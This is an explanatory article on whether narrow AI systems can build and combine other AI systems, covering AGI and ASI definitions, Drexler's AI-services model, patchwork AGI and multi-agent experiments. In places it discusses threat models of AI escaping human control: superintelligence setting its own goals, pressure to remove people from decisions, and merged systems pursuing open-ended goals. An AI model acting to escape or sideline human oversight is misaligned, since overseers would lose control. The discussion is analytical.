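# Narrow AI systems that build other AI systems, and how fast their capabilities spread

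## Narrow, general and superintelligent AI, and what the forecast claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people use their intelligence, such as translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. Writers often classify it by how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. Narrow AI, or artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), is competent at one task or a limited set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. In most accounts of how ASI might arise, people first build an AGI, which then helps to build more capable machines.

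Some forecasters instead expect AI systems that are each good at only a few things to design, train and combine more such systems, so that capability grows and spreads before any single system is generally intelligent. Vanzyl's *AI Superorganisms*, a forecast for the following two years, compares today's models to single-celled organisms. It describes the models as capable but no threat to the world on their own, and says that the right arrangement turns them into self-replicating "superorganisms". Vanzyl expects these superorganisms to take the leading role in directing humanity's future before individual AI agents can outperform people. Eric Drexler's older model of AI as a collection of services, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, also does not require a single general machine, because one of the services is developing new services.

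The forecast contains four claims:

1. Narrow systems can build other narrow systems.
2. Narrow systems can combine into something broader than any one of them.
3. The process can speed itself up, because better AI does more of the research and engineering that produce new AI (AI R&D).
4. The results spread fast from the developer that first has them to other developers and users.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A program that tuned other programs at a steady pace for twenty years would support only the first. A capability can also spread quickly while the most advanced systems stop improving. Besides these four claims, the forecast includes a prediction that all this will happen before any single system is generally intelligent. Nobody can check that prediction without knowing where narrow AI ends, which researchers disagree about.

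### Where the terms come from

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do essentially any work that would otherwise need a human mind. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who co-wrote the paper, coined the term independently in 2001 while suggesting a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which came out in 2007.

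The term "AGI" was something of a rallying cry for Goertzel's circle. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Goertzel recalling that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". These researchers fully expected AGI to become ASI, because they saw nothing special about the human level of intelligence.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise the term "narrow AI", which he used in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for programs that carry out one specific kind of intelligent behaviour in one specific setting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition in *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions are based on what a system can do.

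*AGI Background*, a 2024 briefing from the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation in Washington, describes ANI as a pre-trained tool and includes generative AI, which writes text and draws pictures, in that category. According to the briefing, AGI does not exist yet, but would act more like an agent than a tool, find novel solutions to novel problems, rewrite its own code and learn from moment to moment. ASI would emerge from AGI and set its own goals, independent of human control. In *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance*, Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, compares the three by how much humans control them (Glenn, 2026). He likens ANI to a young child whom parents control, AGI to a teenager whom they partly control, and ASI to an adult whom they no longer control.

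Under these definitions, a machine that outperformed every person at everything but still took orders would be a superintelligence for Bostrom but not for the Millennium Project. Slides on the project's study from the Finnish futures researchers at FFRC (2023) require an ASI to have powers far beyond those of humans and to be independent of them. The definitions also create a problem for the forecast. If rewriting its own code is a mark of AGI, then a narrow system that improves AI software already has one of the marks, and "narrow systems improve AI before AGI arrives" nearly contradicts itself. The project's current web page, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, avoids this problem by defining narrow AI as systems optimised for specific tasks and AGI as AI that could match or exceed human performance across most cognitive domains.

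### Breadth and performance on separate scales

The division into narrow, general and superintelligent AI mixes how many things a system can do with how well it does them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) compares nine earlier definitions of AGI, then proposes a grid that separates the two, with performance in the rows and breadth in the columns. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill. The examples below come from the paper and date from 2023.

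| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Crowdwork platforms where people do the thinking |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
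| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None yet; this cell is ASI |

Stockfish, a chess engine, sits in the bottom row because no human can beat it, and in the narrow column because it only plays chess. The chatbots of 2023 could do far more kinds of task but were far weaker even at their best ones, so neither they nor Stockfish was simply ahead.

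A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most of them and may be superhuman on a few. The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill. For writing English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in it. Morris and colleagues used these rules to put the language models of September 2023 at Level 1. The models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but reached only the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy.

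### Where the language models of 2026 belong

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

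These results put the model in the grid's general column, since it does research mathematics, operates a computer and finds its way through unfamiliar games. Its level is harder to determine. Benchmark scores give the share of problems solved, while the grid's levels depend on the percentage of skilled adults the system beats, and there is no agreed list of tasks over which to count "most". In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) judged current models superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to be AGI, by which they mean Level 2 (Competent AGI). Astra is somewhere around the boundary between Emerging and Competent AGI overall, and several levels higher in mathematics.

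The Millennium Project could call generative AI narrow because its briefing distinguishes pre-trained tools from agents that keep learning, and a pre-trained tool can be very broad. Glenn has not always drawn the line between narrow and general AI in the same place. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper from ChatGPT's early days, Glenn described a "gray area" between the two that included ChatGPT and Gato, a DeepMind network that performed 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm, with one set of weights. Yet Glenn (2025), in a book on the governance of AGI, still describes today's tools as serving limited purposes, such as driving a car.

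A better argument for calling language models narrow is that developers train them on a single task, predicting the next word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, agrees that they are trained this way but doesn't think it makes them narrow. He told Musser that predicting text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so people can ask the model to do an open-ended range of things. He dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach, another of the researchers who took up the term early, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first. His objection is about how a system learns, which the grid deliberately leaves out.

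*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that high scores on individual, often well-known tasks are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, a term that originally meant flexible competence in novel situations. This objection does apply to the grid, because a system will look broader than it is if the sample of tasks favours familiar ones. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers it by using environments designed to be unfamiliar, though the organisation that runs it warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

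### How broad is general, and what is one system?

The grid has only two columns, narrow and general, and much of what the forecast describes would fall between them. A model that writes training code, designs experiments and reads papers, but cannot manage a negotiation, is broader than a chess engine but is not a general intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticise the two-way split for this reason and propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, the grid grades a system by the minimum performance it reaches across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by the number and diversity of the tasks it masters. If generality has levels, "before AGI" becomes a question of degree, and two people who accept the same facts about a system can disagree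 about whether the forecast has come true.

Burnell and colleagues set a stricter standard for breadth. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition, and propose comparing a system with people on each. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, a lower bar than the skilled adults of the grid. But they assess all ten faculties, whereas the grid covers only most tasks. A system could therefore qualify as Competent AGI and still be weak at learning from experience, for example. Burnell and colleagues expect such a system to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Good tests are scarce for the faculties in doubt, including learning, attention and metacognition.

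People also disagree about what to count as one system. Today's models come with tools and instructions, and some can call on other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole assembly, since outsiders often cannot separate the parts and users never interact with the model alone. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large that effect can be.

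*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which agents with complementary skills together do what none of them can do alone. According to *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), an "archipelago" of specialised experts would be genuine general intelligence, because human intelligence itself consists largely of brittle expertise in separate domains. Others reserve the term for systems that compress what they know and reason by analogy. AGI Society assesses each system separately. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalised and checked it. AGI Society therefore does not credit Astra with finding the proposed solution.

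The forecast depends on what counts as a system. If a collection of narrow systems counts as one system, it becomes an AGI as soon as it is broad enough, so general ability cannot arrive before a general system does. The forecast has content only if "system" means a single trained model. It then predicts that collections will reach broad competence while every model inside them still has large gaps. The general-purpose models of 2026 make this harder to test, because many of the parts that developers now combine are already broad.

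### Where superintelligence begins

The boundary between AGI and ASI also depends on whether a system is compared with individuals or groups. In the grid, ASI outperforms every individual human. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. A system that only matched experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI.

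The comparison is between an ASI and tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The ASI reliably does better, perhaps ten times faster, which amounts to at least 100,000 person-years of expert work in about a year. The comparison specifies 2010 technology because people with modern tools and enough time could in principle build an ASI and have it do the job.

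Behind this informal standard stands a formal one, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every computable task:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ, each with its own rewards. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments weigh more. A chess engine does very well in environments that make up a tiny part of the sum and poorly in the rest, so perfect chess hardly raises its score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure computes K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues use it to support a looser point, that intelligence is a continuum on which AGI and ASI are two regions some distance apart.

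They also describe four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI contributes to AI R&D and the resulting better AI contributes more to the next round. In the forecast, the last two routes begin before AI reaches AGI.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's three speeds

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *Is This the Singularity?*).

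Good assumed a machine that is better than people at everything, but his argument needs only its skill at designing machines. With only that assumption, the argument is close to the forecast's first and third claims. Its weak point is the assumption that AI R&D is a narrow skill. Writing code and running experiments may be narrow skills, but choosing which question to pursue, or noticing that a result is too good to be true, may draw on much of what people mean by general intelligence. If so, narrow systems can do parts of the job, people must do the rest, and the overall speed depends on those people.

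Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts possible intelligence explosions by speed. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to build new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, which leaves no time for preparations not already made. Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches roughly human level to the point when it becomes superintelligent. Growth driven by narrow systems would come at least partly before that period, so any of the three speeds could follow years of visible acceleration.

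### Three meanings of "self-replicating"

Writers such as Vanzyl who call AI self-replicating may mean any of three processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A system may copy itself by placing its own files on another computer and running them. Digital systems are well suited to this because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a copy can preserve the program and everything it has in memory. A copy is no more capable than the original, though a thousand copies can do more work at once. "Self-replication" here means only this process, and *Systems that copy themselves* covers whether AI systems can carry it out without human help.

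A system may instead build a different one by writing that system's training code, producing its training data or choosing its design. The new system may be better or worse than the one that built it, or good at something else. *What AI systems have built and trained so far* covers past examples. *When better AI speeds up the building of AI* discusses whether better systems shorten the next round of building, which would make the process recursive improvement.

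A group of systems may also be able to reproduce every tool needed to make the group, even though no member can reproduce itself. A machine shop comes near this. The lathe cuts parts for the milling machine, and the milling machine cuts parts for the lathe. An AI version might have one system that writes code, another that generates data, a third that runs the training and a fourth that tests the result. The group fully reproduces itself only if it can also produce the next coder, generator, trainer and tester without human help. A group made only of software can never do so fully, because it depends on outside supplies of chips and electricity. *How specialised systems could work together and develop further ones* examines how far such a division of labour can go.

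## How specialised systems could work together and develop further ones

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, gives the most detailed account of limited AI systems that build one another. In his model, AI systems provide services, which are tasks performed for a person or another program. Translating a letter is a service, and so is choosing the settings for a translation system's next round of training. Drexler called the model "comprehensive AI services" because he expected the range of services to widen until it covered nearly everything people can do.

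### Drexler's argument

AI R&D consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. Drexler points out that none of them requires competence at everything. If AI can eventually take over any human task, it can take over these too, one at a time. By 2019, programs already tuned the settings of neural networks, searched for better network layouts and discovered new rules for adjusting a network during training. People still had to define the range of options each program searched, and Drexler expected this to depend on human insight for some time.

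Each automated task improves a stock of tools that the whole field shares. Basic research adds algorithms, training methods and software to this stock. Developers use them to make products such as translators, and researchers use them to make better tools. This is recursive improvement, although no particular system has to improve itself.

The last step in the argument is that developing a new service is also a service. Drexler treats general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection of systems that could produce a suitable system for any task on request would have that ability, even if each system could do only one task.

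The conclusion depends on the premise that AI can eventually do any human task, which Drexler adopts as a hypothesis. The argument also includes no timetable, and the tasks that take longest to automate could delay the rest for decades.

### Why no system has to rewrite itself

Older accounts of an intelligence explosion usually feature a machine that edits its own code. Drexler considers this unnecessary, because developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. A finished translation program does not contain the equipment that trained it. People learn a skill and use it with the same brain, but AI developers routinely separate learning from use by training a system and then releasing a fixed version.

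Separating a system's development from its use also has practical advantages. A manufacturer of self-driving cars can collect data from its whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car, whereas a car that learned only from its own trips would learn slowly. Drexler adds that putting the whole development process inside one self-improving agent would not make it simpler, because the agent would need all the same abilities, and its makers would also have to integrate them tightly and make the result work on its own.

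Peter McCluskey, a commentator whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), noticed a parallel between Drexler's view of AI and his earlier work on nanotechnology. In nanotechnology, Drexler had come to favour factories that build with atomic precision over tiny robots that copy themselves. McCluskey observed that in both fields Drexler moved away from systems that copy or improve themselves, towards a decentralised process closer to existing industry.

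### One order, from request to upgrade

Suppose a farmers' cooperative orders a phone app that recognises diseases of cassava, a root crop, from photographs of its leaves. A language system turns the request into a specification and generates questions about which diseases matter, which phones the farmers own, and whether it is worse to miss an infection or raise a false alarm. The cooperative has to answer the last question itself, because the answer depends on what losses its members can bear.

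Another service then checks whether something suitable already exists. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a patch, or tile. If a tile already covers cassava diseases, the order is complete. If not, a nearby service, such as a network that identifies plant species, can serve as a starting point. Slower and more expensive services make new tiles. They are backed by full research systems that search through network designs, training algorithms and data sets.

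In this case the species network is close enough to adapt. A data service gathers photographs from agricultural archives, finds few that show early infection and requests more from the farmers. A plant pathologist labels the leaves where the automatic labels disagree. A design service proposes several versions of the network small enough to run on a phone, and a training service fits each one to the photographs. Nobody needs to intervene at this stage, because the share of correct answers on photographs held back from training shows which version is best.

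A testing service then tries the winner on pictures from unfamiliar farms and finds that the app is right 94% of the time in daylight but only 70% at dusk. The cooperative must decide whether to release the app with a warning or pay for more photographs. After the release, a monitoring service collects cases in which farmers dispute a diagnosis, and the developers use them to train an upgrade. A person again decides whether to release the upgrade.

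Filling the order produces labelled photographs and a trained network, which would give a later order for maize a head start. But neither would help anyone design better AI. The order contributes to recursive improvement only if it also produces something reusable in research, such as a way to train on fewer examples. Specialised applications could therefore spread rapidly without any acceleration in AI R&D.

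Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement. Participation, such as the pathologist's, means acting within the development process, which can cause delays. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching for trouble. Both can happen alongside the process without slowing it. Drexler thinks basic research needs little participation because a new training algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody applies it. Applications need much more guidance because developers have to find out what the client wants. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though none can yet develop its own successor unaided.

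### Patchwork AGI

In Drexler's model, developers decide how to combine the services. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025, revised May 2026), Nenad Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what could happen if nobody planned the combination. They propose that general intelligence may first emerge in a network of agents that each fall short of it. These agents are mostly language models that can act, for example by searching the web or running code, and choose their next step based on the results.

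In their example, a group of agents writes a financial report. A coordinating agent has a second agent find market news and company filings, a third extract revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth write and run code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results. No agent could have produced the analysis alone, but the agents differ mainly in which tools they can use. A single capable model with the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter could write the same report.

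The economic argument for a patchwork is stronger. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the most advanced models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for software that sends each job to the right one. Specialisation can also come from an agent's scaffolding, the instructions and control software around the model. Scaffolding designed for legal work may make an agent worse at other things, so two agents can have different strengths even if they use the same model.

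These agents need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange tasks. Without a shared standard, twenty agents could need as many as 190 custom links, one for each pair, instead of one connection each. In a market, agents could also buy skills they lack, and prices would help them find the cheapest competent supplier without a central coordinator.

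The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel had an earlier plan of this kind. His SingularityNET project set up a decentralised online marketplace where AI programs could offer services to people and each other, intended to join narrow systems into a more general one. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites a 2019 paper by Montes and Goertzel as a precursor.

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI collectives to have some advantages over human organisations. Agents can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and a coordinator can deal with every member directly, which reduces the need for layers of management. A patchwork might develop gradually as agents acquire skills. It might also appear suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinator into a network whose members together already had the necessary skills.

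A network of agents that could do more than any of its members might go unnoticed at first, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking, across many areas of thought, the hardest tasks that groups of agents routinely solve and their members cannot. They would also count, in a weaker sense, a network that hired people for narrow or physical jobs, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. This is a hypothesis about a future network, and it assumes that groups of agents can do substantially more than their best members, which partly depends on how developers combine them.

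### Routing, orchestration and merging

A router sends each request to the system most likely to handle it well. Drexler describes one way to do this. A program represents the task as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and represents every available service in the same way. Training arranges the vectors so that tasks and the services suited to them point in similar directions. The router then compares the task's vector t with each service's vector s:

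similarity(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors almost always score close to 0, so a high score is informative. The search is also fast. Drexler cites a method that finds the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, which the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products. But a router cannot answer a request better than the best system available to it.

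Routing can also happen inside a single network, which then divides labour much as a collection of services does. In a "mixture of experts", one component passes each piece of the input to a few small subnetworks, called experts, from a large pool. In a 2017 translation system, the experts came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning during training, although nobody had assigned them those roles.

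An orchestrator divides a task into parts, delegates them and assembles the results, so the whole system can do things that none of its parts can. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) gives the example of Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, some of which contain other AI models. Orchestration has more overhead than routing because the parts have to exchange information, and the orchestrator can divide the task badly or misinterpret a result.

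Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. Suppose several teams start from the same base model, with weights θ₀, and train copies of it for different tasks. Model i ends up with weights θᵢ. A simple merger adds up the changes:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Each λᵢ controls how much of one model's training to include. If one copy has learned chemistry and another Swahili, the merged model may be able to do both, and it takes no more compute to run than either. The changes can also interfere with each other and damage both skills. This method requires models with the same architecture and works best if they share an ancestor. It cannot combine a chess engine with a language model, for example, whereas an orchestrator can let the language model call the engine.

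### Teams of agents against a single agent

Companies often report that teams of agents outperform single ones, but the teams may have better prompts or use far more computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) controlled for these differences by using the same tools, prompts and computing budget in every configuration. It tested 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which covered web browsing, financial analysis, game planning, office work, software engineering and command-line tasks.

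The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The single agent could use tools and check its own work, but one model made all the decisions. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In decentralised teams, the agents could message one another. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and messaging between agents.

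The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a centralised team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. This is a relative change, so a score of 30% would rise to about 54%. Decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher in web browsing. In game planning, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than the single agent.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination. A single agent can see its whole history, while agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, which use up part of the budget. Teams also amplified errors, by their measure 17.2 times when the agents worked independently and 4.4 times in centralised teams, where the orchestrator caught some errors before combining the results. On simpler tests that require only one answer, adding agents tends to help because they can outvote a mistake.

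Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a pre-registered follow-up, treats this pattern, in which teams help weak agents but hold back strong ones, as the central finding of the earlier study by Kim and colleagues. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in performance. The model did better at the easier task of choosing the best arrangement, doing so correctly for 87% of held-out configurations.

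If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks. But people also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fall below the threshold, so teams would not become obsolete. Results under a fixed budget also show only how best to spend a given amount of computing power, and a company with an urgent problem may be happy to pay for many times as much.

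The experiment is also only a partial test of Drexler's model. Kim and colleagues varied how the agents worked together and how capable the underlying models were, but they did not set out to test whether separately trained cardiology, chemistry and statistics models would do better together than one general model.

### The pressure to remove people

Many of Drexler's services are tools that advise a person, who then decides what to do. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will lose out to agents that act on their own, partly because those agents are faster. If people account for half the time a trading decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the pace. In general, the maximum speed-up is 1/h, where h is the share of the original time that people take. If the cassava app took ten weeks and people's decisions accounted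 for two of them, making everything else instant would make the process five times as fast.

Branwen illustrates the pressure with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

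Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study, or which experiment to run next, can learn more from the same amount of data. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should perform at least as well as a tool.

This is a good argument against relying on people to approve every step, but a system can make more of its own decisions and still be specialised. A cassava classifier that chose which photographs to have labelled would be more of an agent, but would still be limited to cassava. Drexler's model also allows for agents with limited jobs. Removing people from the process would shorten each round, which would strengthen the forecast that narrow systems can speed up AI development.

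The disagreement is sharper over who makes the large decisions. Drexler expects leaders to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed and they can evaluate an AI system's advice before acting on it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler while writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubts this would last. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out. The remaining systems might then merge into one that pursues an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

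### Tasks that resist division

Ngo accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He mainly doubted whether a collection of services could compete with such an AGI once it became possible. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system.

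Part of the difficulty is that many tasks have no obvious divisions. Ngo gives the example of writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while the writing kept changing that impression. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and another could write about them. An AI system might still have separate parts, as the brain does, but training might find better divisions than people could design or even understand. Researchers had already seen networks trained on a whole task outperform systems made from hand-designed stages.

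Legal, medical and research services all need to read, reason and plan, so it may be more efficient to build those abilities once than separately for each service. Somebody or something also has to choose the right services for an unfamiliar problem. Ngo thinks this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it much like the AGI that the services were supposed to replace.

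Hanson defended Drexler by comparing AI services with companies. *How Lumpy AI Services?* describes the dispute as one about "lumpiness", or how many tasks a single service must cover to be efficient. Firms face a similar choice when deciding whether to make something or buy it. They tend to make things that require close coordination with their main decisions or are hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Most scholars now think that even unregulated capitalism would not produce the few giant firms that Marx and Engels expected. Hanson thinks people make the same mistake about software when they underestimate how much internal structure a large system needs.

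The comparison with firms explains when services should stay separate, but it does not show that they will. Firms become much harder to manage as they grow because managers can attend to only so much and information gets lost between departments. Making a model larger has different drawbacks. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that both sides are right about some tasks. Financial analysis divides well among several agents, while planning under tight constraints suffers when they share it.

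### One general model in place of many

Evidence against the simplest version of Drexler's model soon appeared. A month after he published his report, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt many tasks without separate training for each. Its successors could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, tasks that in 2019 might each have seemed to need a separate service.

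*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 critique, uses costs to explain the change. Suppose automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Automating 100 tasks would then cost $100 trillion, and companies would work through them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost only about $1.1 trillion. Once the general model existed, many tasks would be automated suddenly, the kind of lump Hanson had considered unlikely.

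The figures are invented, and the result depends on how much of the cost the tasks share. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation cost another $500 billion, automating 100 tasks would cost $50.5 trillion. The general model would then save about half the money, and the wave would be much slower.

The critique also notes that only a few companies can afford to train the best general models, so the specialised systems are built from a handful of models and can inherit the same flaws. It still predicts specialisation, because large models cost more to run. A translation service does not need everything a model would need to know to run a company, so its developer can adapt a general model to translation and then compress it. A commenter on LessWrong, where the critique was also posted, thought that this conceded too much to Drexler, since GPT-4 was already more unified than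 his report would have led readers to expect.

### Drexler's replies

Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and accepted part of this criticism. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and had not foreseen that one general technology would provide so many. He thought language models weakened but did not refute his claim that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. But he pointed out that developers still adapted general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and he thought the models' general ability had made this specialisation easier.

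Two years later, he made a stronger case for specialists in *Orchestrating Intelligence*. The cost of training a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. Since developers usually increase both together, a model with ten times as many parameters costs about 100 times as much to train:

cost ∝ parameters × training text ∝ parameters²

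The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together, the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, and each would be much cheaper to run.

The specialists would know less than the total suggests. Each would have to learn grammar, common facts and basic reasoning, so the 10,000 models would store much of the same knowledge 10,000 times. This is a version of Ngo's point about shared abilities. Developers can avoid the repetition by adapting one base model many times, but then most of the specialists' competence comes from a generalist.

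Drexler also acknowledges that specialised models need people who know the field, and cardiologists, for example, rarely know how to train a neural network. This made it easier for AI companies to build ever larger general models. He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle by guiding experts through collecting data, choosing a design and testing the model. Better coordination would then make specialised models more useful, which would encourage people to develop more of them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues for specialisation, and questions whether even human intelligence is truly general.

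In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, on his *AI Prospects* site, Drexler returns to his original claim that AI development can accelerate without a self-improving machine. His example is automatic differentiation, which calculates how a change in each weight would affect a network's errors. Researchers once had to derive these calculations by hand for every new kind of model. When software such as Theano automated this, many more people could experiment with neural networks, and some of their results led to better tools. More recent methods for choosing a network's settings often need only a tenth as much computing as a simple search through all the options.

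Drexler expects such savings to accumulate across coding, data preparation and running experiments. He argues that removing one bottleneck makes only a modest difference, because researchers soon run into the next, but that removing all of them would bring about a revolution. His examples show that tools can help to build better tools, but not that each round will be faster than the last. Whether it will be depends on the growth equations in *When better AI speeds up the building of AI*.

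Drexler's 2025 account also gives general models a much larger role than his report did. They interpret requests, choose specialists and judge the results, so that "generality itself becomes a specialty". He thinks an orchestrator needs to know what to ask for more than it needs the answers, and could direct enormous resources with few abilities of its own. Ngo's objection was that choosing the right services for an unfamiliar problem takes a broad understanding of the world. Biomni supports this objection, because a general-purpose language model coordinates its hundreds of narrow tools.

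## What AI systems have built and trained so far

Programs have helped to build AI systems for about a decade, but people now leave far more of the work to them. Early programs searched through options that people had listed. Language models later wrote code that followed a person's plan, and then began to run whole experiments towards a goal they were given. Researchers have only recently tested whether AI can work out which ideas are worth pursuing, and so far it has done much worse at this.

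### Searching a space that people defined

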